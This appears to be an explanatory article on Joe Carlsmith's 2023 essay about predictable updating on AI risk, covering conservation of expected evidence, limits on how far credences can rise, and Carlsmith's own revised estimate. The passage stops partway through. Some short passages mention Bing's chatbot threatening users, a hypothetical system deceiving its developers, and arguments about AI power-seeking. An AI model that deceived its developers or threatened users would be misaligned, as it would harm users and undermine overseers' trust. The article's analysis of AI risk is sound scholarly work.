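# Joe Carlsmith's "Predictable Updating About AI Risk": expected evidence, gut feeling and future worry

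## The rule behind the essay and its common misreading, 2007 to early 2023

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is an essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He published it on 8 May 2023 on his own website and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It concerns a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. A company releases a new AI system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, people try it out, and many who had not feared an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI become much more afraid of one. (Misaligned AI means systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Carlsmith's shorthand for the catastrophe is "doom".)

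Carlsmith argues that people who already expect AI to improve a great deal, and expect that improvement to frighten them, should be that frightened now. He thinks many aren't because their "gut", his word for felt expectation, lags behind their "head", or explicit, reasoned belief, and he counts his own published estimate of the risk as one result of this lag. If people worried ahead of time properly, he writes, they would "in expectation" be just as scared when the next system arrives as they were before. The phrase "in expectation" comes from a rule of probability that is short, easy to prove and very often misremembered.

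### The rule

A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person assigns to a claim. Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities, and their standard way of changing them is called conditioning. A person who learns some evidence E replaces the old credence in a hypothesis H with P(H|E), the probability of H given E. This change is called an update.

Suppose someone is about to find out whether E is true. H can be true along with E or without it, so

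P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Putting that into each term gives the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E).

The right-hand side is also the person's forecast of their own future credence. P(H|E) is the credence they will hold if E turns up, P(H|not-E) is the credence they will hold if it does not, and the weights are how likely they now think each result is. So their present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible future credences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this rule in his 2007 blog post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

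Yudkowsky's opening example is a priest, Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their accusers. A wicked life proved a woman guilty, and so did a good life, since witches take care to appear virtuous. Under the rule this cannot work. If a good life raises the probability of witchcraft, a wicked life must lower it, or else the accuser should have held the higher credence before asking any questions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post rearranged the equation to bring this out:

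0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E).

Each bracket is the size of a possible move, and it is multiplied by that move's probability. The two products have to cancel, but the moves don't have to be the same size or equally likely.

### Direction and size

In the common misreading, the rule applies to each change in belief rather than to the average change. A rational person then cannot predict which way the next piece of evidence will move their belief, because if they could, they would already have changed it.

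Carlsmith refutes this with the example of someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the question. They should be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%, but they should not raise it in advance, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. The 99% chance of gaining one percentage point offsets the 1% chance of losing 99, so the expected credence stays at 99% even though a rise is almost certain.

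Yudkowsky stated the rule correctly in 2007. His post includes the words "on average" and explains that a high chance of weak evidence for a view must go with a low chance of strong evidence against it. People later dropped the qualification. Abram Demski, a researcher in the same circle, put "you can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" first among the mistakes he listed in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), and admitted that he had used a wrong version of the rule himself for some time. His counterexample is a person who mostly believes a universal law. A single exception to the law would destroy the belief, so every day without one must strengthen it slightly, and the person can be as confident of that strengthening as of the law itself. Demski allows that the simplified rule is often roughly true. It holds exactly when the starting credence is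 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

The misreading persisted after Demski's correction. In March 2022 *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* (2022) presented it as advice that a good reasoner should resemble an efficient stock market, with future changes of mind that remain "completely unpredictable". The same month the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), looked at forecasts that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April. They had fallen almost daily, from 69% to 14% in two weeks. Alexander compared this to a share price falling for twenty days in a row, which should tempt someone to bet against it, and wondered whether forecasters were biased against updating. He then added a correction from a reader, who pointed out that the forecast for a particular iodine-131 atom decaying by 1 April also falls steadily, unless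 the atom decays, in which case it jumps to 100%.

A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a reply to Alexander, imagined a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The right price at the start is about 65%. After one roll without a zero it is 61%, then 57%, and so on down to nothing. On the first day there is a nine in ten chance of that small drop and a one in ten chance of a jump to 100%, which average out to the starting 65%. The same reader gave a counterexample from the stock market, which was supposed to support the misreading. When a buyer offers $200 a share for a company trading at $100, the price jumps to perhaps $170, then creeps upwards until the deal closes, because each uneventful day removes some of the risk that it will collapse.

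Whether real forecasters update too slowly is a separate, empirical question. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that pools the public's forecasts. If the crowd moved too slowly, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another rise the next. Across the whole set, a rise tended to be followed by a fall, probably because questions with few forecasts are noisy. The busiest questions did show slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it had vanished by the second day. This is reassuring about forecasts that move over days, but it is much weaker evidence about opinions on AI that shift over years.

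Two months later Yudkowsky himself wrote the best-known version of the misreading. To be a slightly better Bayesian, he said on Facebook, is to watch others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", so that one's own life can be "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by the pseudonymous Jotto999, quotes the remark as a jibe at Metaculus forecasters. Their forecasts of when a weak form of general AI would arrive had just moved sharply on the news of Gato, a DeepMind system that could both play games and handle language.

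The remark is defensible as a complaint about that one question. One commenter on Jotto999's post thought the forecasters should have moved sooner, since Gato only combined parts that researchers had already published. But another commenter, who had forecast on the question and moved his own date from 2034 to 2026, gave a respectable reason for waiting. Until Gato appeared, he had doubted that anyone would bother to put those particular abilities into a single system. The remark is wrong, though, as a general description of a good Bayesian. Each step of a simple random walk is as likely to go up as down, but credences only have to form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one. Many martingales drift one way for a long time before they jump back.

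In a 2022 reply to both Yudkowsky and Alexander, Gregory Lewis agreed that questions with deadlines produce steady trends, but added that ordinary learning does too whenever the starting credence is not 50%. In his example, someone in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If Macron will probably win, the next piece of news will probably favour him too. Favourable news raises the forecast to 63%, while unfavourable news is more surprising and lowers it to 54%. Lewis did not state the odds of each, but they follow from the rule. A gain of three points balances a loss of six only if good news is twice as likely as bad. A forecaster who makes no mistakes during such a campaign will therefore most often see a run of small rises.

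Lewis also showed that trying to get ahead of the trend can worsen a forecaster's score. In the example, a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions, a bolder forecaster gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. The forecaster will look prescient, because the crowd moved towards the bolder forecast nine times out of ten. Yet on the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, the forecaster gets 0.196 and the crowd 0.180, because the single miss adds more error than the nine correct forecasts remove.

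By early 2023 the misreading had become a catchphrase in arguments about AI. People who were gradually becoming more worried were told to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* replied with a model of doom that works like the die example. Suppose that either AI will destroy humanity or someone, at an unknown time, will first work out how to align it. Each month without a solution slightly raises the probability of catastrophe, and a convincing solution would lower it sharply. Someone who holds this view should expect to grow slowly more worried, but should not adopt that future level of worry now. The post accepts that large updates are sometimes right. For example, someone who thinks one specific obstacle stands between today's systems and dangerous ones, and then sees it overcome, should become much more worried at once.

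A commenter on the same post raised a possibility that the catchphrase omits. When a steady trend does come from an error, the error may be counting the same evidence repeatedly, as when a person hears one acquaintance after another announce a conversion and all the conversions stem from a single argument. That person should then lower their confidence, although from outside the trend looks just like that of someone who is updating too slowly.

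Carlsmith agrees. He imagines a reader who is 95% confident that Trump will win, sees the slogan on Twitter, and moves to 100% to avoid updating predictably later. He also chides a "prominent doomer" whose line about sane people with self-respect left out "in expectation", though the doomer knew better. His own complaint about rising worry is therefore narrower than the slogan. A foreseeable rise is acceptable if a possible fall balances it. But the essay's most forceful point is that the rule also limits the probability people can give to their credence one day doubling or growing tenfold.

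### What the rule assumes

The proof is only three lines long because it assumes that the person has a single coherent set of credences, covering both the hypothesis and every result they might observe, and that they respond to each result by conditioning. The rule fails when something other than evidence will change the person's beliefs. Someone about to enter a brainwashing machine that will convince them the moon is made of green cheese has no reason to believe it today, and someone who expects to forget a password by next week should not become less confident of it now.

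Philosophers call the same idea Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that a person's present credence should match the credence they expect to hold later. Van Fraassen defended it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to a person when offered but together guarantee a loss. Because of cases like the machine, most defenders of Reflection apply it only to future selves who will have learned something and reasoned well.

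In *Rational Polarization* (2023), MIT philosopher Kevin Dorst challenges a subtler assumption of the standard model, that people are always certain what their evidence supports. He calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how to respond to it. He proves that if evidence is never ambiguous, the updates a person can expect to improve their accuracy and decisions are exactly those that obey Reflection, but that when evidence can be ambiguous, some updates meet the same standard and still shift credence, on average, in a foreseeable direction.

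Dorst's example is a word puzzle. A fair coin decides whether Haley sees a string of letters and blanks that an English word can complete (heads) or one that no word fits (tails). She has seven seconds to look, and if a word exists, she has an even chance of finding it. On the standard account, she learns only whether she found one. Dorst thinks she may also be picking up on whether the string is "word-like", without being certain that she is, and that her rational credence should reflect this.

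| What happens | Probability | Credence in a word, standard account | Credence in a word, Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, about 0.58 |

Haley's credence is at least as close to the truth in Dorst's column as in the standard one, and it is closer in the middle case. Yet it starts at one half, and she can expect it to end up higher.

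*Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* (2023) gave the Bayesian reply within months. It argues that if Haley notices something word-like about the string, that is an observation, and she can have credences beforehand about how often it accompanies a real word. Once her prior covers every combination of noticing or not noticing and word or no word, the ambiguity is gone, and so is the expected shift. The post adds that "word-like", as Dorst defines it, applies exactly when a word exists, so his model lets Haley's credence respond to the fact she is trying to discover. The post accepts that people violate the rule, because nobody can keep consistent credences about everything they might see, but it counts the violations as errors.

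A commenter on that reply tried to turn the expected shift into a sure loss. Suppose Haley expects her credence in heads to average 0.52 after the search. A trader buys from her a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 50 cents, along with the right to buy a matching ticket on tails for 48 cents after the search. The trader is then certain to get a dollar for 98 cents. But Haley has to agree to the second price today, when she still thinks the tails ticket is worth 50 cents, and she can refuse. If the trader instead waits and pays the fair price under her new credence, then on the numbers in the table the trader gains about 8 cents on average but loses about 17 cents whenever the coin lands tails. Because the trader can lose, this is not a Dutch book and Dorst's claim stands, though losing money on average is still uncomfortable for someone whose credences are supposed to be rational.

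The two sides disagree about whether a rational response can depend on features of the evidence that a person cannot reliably detect. In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) take a position partly between them, showing that the usual accuracy-based case for planning to condition extends to some situations in which people cannot perfectly tell what their evidence is. The dispute matters for worry about AI because Dorst expects ambiguity wherever evidence is complicated and informed people disagree. But ambiguity alone does not produce a shift in one direction. Excusing a foreseeable rise in worry on these grounds would require showing that signs of danger are easier to recognise than signs of safety, as a completed word is easier to recognise than the absence of one.

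## How much more worried one may expect to become: the essay's argument of May 2023

Carlsmith says that people should never think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. In general, the chance that a credence ever grows x-fold is at most 1/x. The essay doesn't prove this, but it can be proved from the rule in a few lines.

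### Proof of the limit

Let p be a person's present credence and C their credence on some future date. They don't yet know what C will be, but it can't be negative, and by conservation of expected evidence it must average p. Suppose there is a probability r that C will be at least x times p. Those cases alone add at least r × xp to the average, and the other cases can't subtract anything, so

r × xp ≤ p, which means r ≤ 1/x.

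This is Markov's inequality. It covers only one date, so it could miss a credence that doubles in 2027 and sinks again by 2030. To bound the chance of ever reaching xp, we can suppose that the person stops updating as soon as their credence gets there. Their final credence would still average p, because the credence they stop at already equals the average of those they would hold later. Markov's inequality therefore applies to the stopped credence too. This stronger result is the maximal inequality for martingales, which textbooks credit to the mathematicians Jean Ville and Joseph Doob.

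In plain terms, a person who trusts their future self expects a claim to be true a tenth of the time when they have reached 10% confidence in it. If they are at 1% now and think they will probably reach 10%, they are already treating the claim as more likely than 1%. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, mention the extreme case, in which a Bayesian can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time.

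A credence has a 1/x chance of growing x-fold only if it otherwise drops to zero. Someone at 1% can assign a 50% chance to reaching 2% if their credence would otherwise fall to zero, but only a one-in-three chance if it would otherwise fall to 0.5%.

### Sceptics and doomers

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely should not expect to become much more worried about it. Going from .01% to .1% adds only 0.09 percentage points, but it is a tenfold rise, so a person at .01% should be at least 90% sure that they will never reach .1%.

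Carlsmith's main example is David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed his 2021 report on AI risk and put the probability of doom by 2070 at .00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence can give at most a .01% chance that it will ever reach .2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. If GPT-6 turns out to be impressive enough to move them to 1%, they must have given at most a one in 50,000 chance to its being that impressive. If they had thought it more likely than not, seeing it could at most double their credence, to .00004%.

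Carlsmith also uses the limit in reverse, to find the lowest credence a person can consistently hold today. He imagines a sceptic who will stay below one in a thousand until the argument for doom has passed conventional academic tests, such as publication in *Nature*. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper in the next ten years, and would go above 1% on reading it, their credence should already be above one in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to people who say they will worry once the experts do, unless they think the experts almost certainly won't.

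The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone 99.99% confident of doom has a .01% credence in survival. If their confidence in doom fell to 99%, their credence in survival would be a hundred times higher, so they can give at most a 1% chance to such a fall ever happening.

Thorstad can avoid this limit by holding no credence, since it applies only to people who hold one. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now considers his figure "too generous", but also that he doubts whether estimating AI risk currently "makes good methodological sense", and Carlsmith suspects that this doubt is the deeper disagreement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives one reason to hold no credence. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they are predicting. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might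 vary by 20% depending on which past data an insurer uses, but human extinction by AI has no reference class, so forecasters have to choose a comparison by intuition.

That is a good reason to distrust one in five million as much as one in twenty, but not to treat the risk as negligible, since someone who cannot estimate a probability does not know that it is small. Thorstad's more recent case for scepticism, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), rests on the quality of the arguments. He accepts that power would help AI systems achieve many different goals, but denies that anyone has shown that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, just as the usefulness of money does not show that most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it. He wants an argument as strong as the concern that governments now show. A sceptic of this kind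 does not need a precise probability, but still has to consider how likely such an argument is to appear and how worried they would be if it did.

### Moving towards the truth

Carlsmith also argues that in many situations, though not all, people should expect their credences to move towards whatever they now think is true. A scientist who doesn't believe in God, for example, should expect to die with even less faith than she has now, since God will probably never appear before her in a tower of flames. Someone who thinks doom unlikely should likewise usually expect to become less worried, and would need to explain why they secretly expected the opposite. The reassurance might come from an AI winter (a long slump in progress and funding), better tools for inspecting what goes on inside AI systems, or a lack of any sign that the systems deceive people.

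Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer of the 2021 report, makes a related prediction about risks that people have only just noticed. It can be reasonable to start with a credence of about 10% that such a risk will lead to existential catastrophe. If people later come to understand the risk much better, there should be about a 90% chance that they will be relieved. This relief never comes for risks that resist analysis, which may help explain why people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse.

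One version of Carlsmith's claim holds without exception. Let H be the claim in question and V the variance of C, which is the average squared distance between C and p. Among all the cases in which a person ends up at a given credence, they expect H to be true in that same proportion. High values of C are therefore over-represented among the cases where H is true, and the average there, written E[C | H true], is

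E[C | H true] = E[C²]/p = (p² + V)/p = p + V/p.

If H is false, the average is p − V/(1 − p). Unless the evidence is certain to change nothing, V is positive and the average credence moves toward the truth, although the most likely single change may be away from it.

A commenter on the essay objected that someone predicting the outcome of a random walk updates at every step, and that half the steps lead away from the truth. The share is slightly less than half. If the question is whether 101 coin tosses will produce more heads than tails, the first toss agrees with the final majority about 54% of the time. But the commenter is right that when evidence arrives in many small pieces, a single piece is hardly more likely to move a prediction toward the truth than away from it. The tendency Carlsmith describes may then be visible only over a long period.

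### The waterfall

Carlsmith himself gives a more serious exception, which he credits to Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher. Someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, and they can't tell the size in advance. They now put their chance of dying at 8%, and they are 80% sure that they will put it at 10% after a mile, even though they will probably survive.

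It helps to imagine a hundred such boats.

| What lies ahead | Boats | Credence in dying after one mile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waterfall | 20 | 0% | Survive |
| Small waterfall | 72 | 10% | Survive |
| Big waterfall | 8 | 10% | Die |

Of the 92 boats that survive, 72 (78%) carry someone who became more worried after the first mile. The survivors' average worry still falls, from 8% to 7.8%, because worry drops to zero for the 20 who see the sign. The formula gives the same figure.

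Grace's other example is a long car trip planned for 3 pm, with a 10% chance of falling through. As 3 pm approaches and nothing stops the trip, the risk of an accident that day goes up a little. Once the car is on the road, the risk goes down with each mile driven without one.

In both examples the harm depends on an earlier event. If the event has probability q, and the harm has probability s once the event is certain, the risk is q × s beforehand and s afterwards. Confirming the event therefore multiplies the risk by 1/q, which is 1.25 for the waterfall and about 1.11 for the car. These are the largest increases the limit allows for events with those probabilities, because the risk falls to zero if the event does not happen.

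Some sceptical views of AI have this structure, with the event being the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Someone might give AGI by 2070 a 60% chance, and doom a 2% chance if it arrives. Their credence in doom is 1.2% today, and they should expect it to climb towards 2% as the years pass without an AI winter. But anyone who thinks AGI more likely than not can use this structure to explain a doubling at most. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith lists the six probabilities behind Thorstad's estimate, and the first is a 75% chance that the relevant systems become feasible by 2070. Confirming that they will would raise Thorstad's estimate by only a third.

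Carlsmith applies the same test to a passenger who sees no sign and raises their probability of dying from a big waterfall to 50%. The missing sign only justifies a rise to 10%. The passenger must either have met other surprising evidence or have started with probabilities that didn't match their real expectations.

### Warning signs

The waterfall example works only because a big waterfall sounds the same as a small one from a mile away. Suppose instead that half of the big ones make a roar that passengers can hear after the first mile. Passengers in four of the hundred boats hear it, and their credence jumps to 100%. Those in twenty boats see the sign, and their credence drops to zero. Those in the other 76 see no sign and hear no roar, and since only four of these boats are heading for a big waterfall, their credence falls to 5.3%. Most passengers heading for a waterfall become less worried.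 The missing sign and the silence together are reassuring whenever more than about 22% of big waterfalls are audible.

So a sceptic who expects to grow more worried has to believe that little evidence about the danger itself will arrive before AGI does. Carlsmith leaves open whether this is true. He thinks some dangers may stay hidden until things go badly wrong, but he expects clues about others and urges people to look hard for them.

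Some worriers believe that no reassuring clues are possible, because everything will seem fine until the moment AI systems kill everyone. They therefore don't count the absence of trouble as evidence of safety, which is coherent only if they also don't count trouble as evidence of danger. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern, but for comfort would accept only a priori arguments, meaning arguments from reasoning alone. This violates the rule. Suppose a worrier who puts the risk at 50% sees a 30% chance that the next system will deceive its developers, and would raise their estimate to 70% if it did. If the system behaves honestly, they have to lower their estimate to about 41%. If they think honest behaviour justifies a smaller drop, they must also plan a smaller rise in response to deception.

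### Credences that swing

Many people's worry about AI fluctuates. Carlsmith says that on some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems suspiciously specific. Such swings can be legitimate if they average out. But a person who expects many days above 50% can't comfortably say 1% today, because under the limit, someone at 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%.

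Augenblick and Rabin turned this thought into a general test. They measure the uncertainty of a person with credence p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squares of all the person's changes in credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If the person will eventually learn the answer, expected movement therefore equals their initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

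Their example is someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The person's credence starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

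When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test after the economists removed changes that looked like trading noise. The forecasters' excess movement suggests that they overreacted to news or forgot what they already knew, which is nearly the opposite of the lag that worries Carlsmith. This is only weak evidence against him, because the test is poor at detecting a slow drift towards one answer, and Augenblick and Rabin recommend other tests for that.

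A commenter on the essay applied the limit to someone whose credence keeps moving between 20% and 30%. The probability of moving up is at most 20/30, or 2/3. Moving down raises the credence in survival from 70% to 80%, so its probability is at most 7/8. A full swing up and back down therefore has at most a 7/12 chance, and ten in a row have less than a 0.5% chance. The chance of one swing every fortnight for a year is less than one in a million. A Bayesian who starts at 20% should expect no more than three such moves, up or down, before learning the answer.

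Grace suggested to Carlsmith a kinder explanation for people whose credences swing more than this. They may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which part is prominent that day. The swings would then come from memory, and no single answer would be their considered credence. Carlsmith wonders whether this changes what the rule requires, or whether the average of the answers must still obey it.

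Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a well-calibrated person who thinks about AI a lot should make many small changes to their credence. In his model, a credence starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time until it reaches zero or 100%. The squared changes must add up to 0.25 on average, and each step adds 0.0001, so the walk takes an average of 2,500 steps, or four or five a week over ten years. Larger changes should be much rarer because each adds more to the total. One reader whose credence often shifted by five points within three weeks calculated that a person starting at 50% should make only about 100 such changes in a decade, and concluded that they were updating too much.

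A respondent named Lawrence objected that the conclusion depends on how the evidence arrives. If doom is equally likely at any time in the next ten years and gives no warning, a credence of 50% will fall by about a tenth of a point each week and will jump by more than a point only if the catastrophe happens. He also pointed out that an average can be far from the typical case. Kwa's walk takes 99 steps on average when it starts from 1%, but half the time it ends after one step.

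The two then agreed in a joint statement that models of both kinds exist, but that a sufficiently clever observer can almost always find some evidence before the end. They also agreed that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) make many small updates, which improve their accuracy, but they advised against consciously trying to make more small updates. If Kwa is right that evidence about AI arrives nearly every week, the waterfall is a poor model of AI risk. A rational person's worry should then often fall as well as rise, and years of increases with hardly a decrease would be hard to defend.

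### The potato president

Carlsmith warns against applying any of this mechanically, and illustrates the point with a dialogue. One character demands to know the probability that the next American president will be a potato. The other resists, then says one in 10^50, and on being mocked changes it to one in 10^40. The first character then calls the second a bad Bayesian, because the probability has just grown more than a billionfold, a change the second should have thought almost impossible a moment earlier.

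The accusation is silly because the second character never had a credence of one in 10^50. The character gave both figures under pressure, as attempts to say "very low", and didn't change the number in response to evidence. Carlsmith thinks people have poor intuitions about extreme probabilities and that the limit becomes brittle when they apply it to such numbers. He still considers the probability of AI doom worth debating, and very different from that of a potato presidency.

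Thorstad's estimate lies between the two. One of its six components is a .1% chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. If he had written 1%, which feels much the same, his total would have been ten times higher without any new evidence. The one in 50,000 limit on his ever reaching 1% is therefore no more reliable than the estimate it comes from. But even a sceptic who starts at .01%, which is 500 times Thorstad's figure, has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 1%.

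## Why Carlsmith came to trust his gut less, and what went wrong with his 5% estimate

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%. This was much less extreme than Thorstad's figure, but he now thinks it failed a similar test because it did not match how worried he actually expected to be later. He blames his feeling of calm, which he used to treat as evidence.

### An unconvinced gut

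Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013, from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later persuaded him that the argument was serious, but he still felt no fear. He could picture the burnt cities of a nuclear war and the body bags of a pandemic, but for AI he had only "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. Late one night at the institute, he asked a passer-by how to picture AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

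Many people he met in the field also accepted the argument and still expected life to go on as normal. He took this as a reason for doubt, and explained why in a June 2023 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. He said that people often hold intellectual opinions to show which group they belong to, whereas evolution shaped gut feeling to track real dangers, such as a tiger or a falling boulder. Someone who says they believe in a danger but feels nothing may only be siding with their friends. His rule in those days was to crunch the numbers and then go with his gut.

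He still partly holds this view. He thinks people should stop and wonder when they neither feel nor act on what they say they believe, and he warns that anyone urging them to ignore their gut may be trying to get past a useful defence. He also told the Future of Life Institute about past false alarms. The "population bomb" argument was simple and seemed compelling at first, but it was badly wrong. At school he admired a documentary that claimed the Earth would become like Venus unless people overthrew global capitalism almost at once. He is glad he didn't upend his life over it.

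### War and death

Two comparisons helped weaken Carlsmith's trust in his gut. The first comes from Katja Grace, who points out that the Second World War was also abstract in 1935, because it hadn't happened yet. Carlsmith adds that a young man leaving for the front may correctly predict that the trenches will be foul and that some of his friends will die, and still be shocked by the reality. The second comparison is with death. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a scan and an estimate of the months they have left can still come as news. The patient's earlier lack of dread was no evidence of immortality, and Carlsmith questions whether gut feelings about death reflect the research on longevity.

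Both comparisons show that a lack of fear is weak evidence of safety, but they are less useful for judging how probable a danger is. The recruit and the patient already had roughly the right probabilities, and they learned how bad the outcome would be. Carlsmith draws this distinction himself when he says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count while the soldier knows what a casualty means. But in that case, the journalist is the better person to ask about the odds. Similarly, meeting a frightening AI system might teach someone how terrible a catastrophe would be without giving them any reason to think it more likely.

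The best reply is that the two are hard to separate for AI. Someone who hasn't grasped what "superintelligence" refers to may be estimating the risk from something much weaker. Carlsmith says such words take a lot of "realization", and his own experience with language models suggests he is right.

### Surprised by what he had expected

By 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. Carlsmith knew this work and expected language models to improve fast, but when he first used the models of early 2023, they still felt to him like a "fire alarm". Looking back, he noticed that he had pictured almost nothing when he thought about AGI, partly because he assumed that the real future couldn't look like science fiction. He had talked to Siri, for example, but had never really imagined that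 people would be able to simply talk to a much smarter system and be understood.

A reader of the essay described the same experience with Covid. She had accepted that it would be very serious and even emailed her university to ask for remote classes, but she was still shocked when the university closed.

Trevor Levin, who discussed this with Carlsmith, suggested calling it "noticing your non-confusion". The name plays on the advice to notice confusion, which means treating surprise as a sign that your beliefs are wrong. Here the explicit beliefs were fine, and the surprise showed that the person wasn't using information they already had.

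Carlsmith's clearest example is about a different question, whether we live in a computer simulation. In April 2023 researchers published a paper about 25 AI agents living in a small world like the one in *The Sims*. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days the agents spread invitations and asked each other out on dates. After reading the paper, Carlsmith felt more inclined to think that he was in a simulation. But he had already been almost sure that he would see something like this one day, and a friend had said as much months before. If he had been 95% sure, the paper could have multiplied his credence that he was in a simulation by at most 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%. He expects people to make the same mistake about AI sentience, once systems have charismatic human faces and argue well for their own inner lives.

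A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong doubted that progress in language models had been so foreseeable. From about 2018 to 2021, some people took OpenAI's claim that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, calculated that a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, and concluded that the trend would soon break and an AI winter would follow, unless AGI came first. Compute was actually doubling every six to ten months, and models gained more from it than the early scaling laws predicted. People who had reasoned this way learned something new from the models of 2023, so some of their alarm was an ordinary update.

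Other events in the months before the essay made Carlsmith feel that things were "just like they said", "they" being people worried about AI. Google declared a "Code Red", Microsoft's chief executive announced a race, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. The host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast asked him why more capable systems should increase anyone's fear when none had yet caused a disaster. Carlsmith replied that the danger was always supposed to begin above some threshold of capability, so the harmlessness of weaker systems was not much evidence against it. Yet he counted Bing's behaviour as somewhat disturbing evidence. Conservation of expected evidence allows this only if he also takes a little comfort from chatbots that behave well.

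### The GPT-6 example

Carlsmith uses a hypothetical GPT-6 to show how a lagging gut produces an inconsistent estimate. Someone is 80% confident that the model will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their credence today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

They will probably become more worried, but an 80% chance of rising by eight points balances a 20% chance of falling by 32.

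In 2023, however, GPT-6 is far away, and the person feels little when they think about it. They may simply answer 10%, without considering the two cases separately. Or they may consider them, reason that a scary GPT-6 would mean AGI is close, and guess that doom would then be 20% likely:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%.

The arithmetic is correct, but 20% is not what the person will believe when they meet the model.

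Carlsmith says that a bookmaker could in principle exploit this, and describes the first trade. The later trades are filled in here. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom happens, and the winner can still collect. The person agrees today to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary. They expect the ticket to be worth only $20 in that case, so $30 seems a good price. They also pay $12 today for a side bet that returns $15 if GPT-6 is scary, which is a fair price for someone 80% confident that it will be. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary, they then value the doom ticket at $50 and willingly buy it back for $45.

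| | GPT-6 is scary | GPT-6 is not scary |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the doom ticket | +$30 | no sale |
| Buying it back | −$45 | no purchase |
| Side bet, after its $12 cost | +$3 | −$12 |
| Total | −$12 | −$12 |

The person loses $12 whether or not doom follows. The bookmaker has to know that the person's credence will rise above 45% when they see a scary GPT-6, and the two must agree on what counts as scary. The bookmaker doesn't need an opinion about AI. If the person's credence stays at 20%, they will refuse to buy the ticket back, and the bookmaker will be left with an ordinary bet on doom.

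People can always turn down suspicious bets, as one commenter objected, but they will still value the same ticket at $20 when they imagine the circumstances and $50 when those circumstances arrive. They may also use the wrong price in real decisions. Carlsmith mentions the possibility of regretting how much alignment work one did. The trades don't show which price is wrong, though. A bookmaker could exploit someone with a flying phobia in the same way, by trading with them at home and again on the plane, and there the price they gave at home would be the better one.

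### From 5% to more than 10%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith split the argument for doom into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

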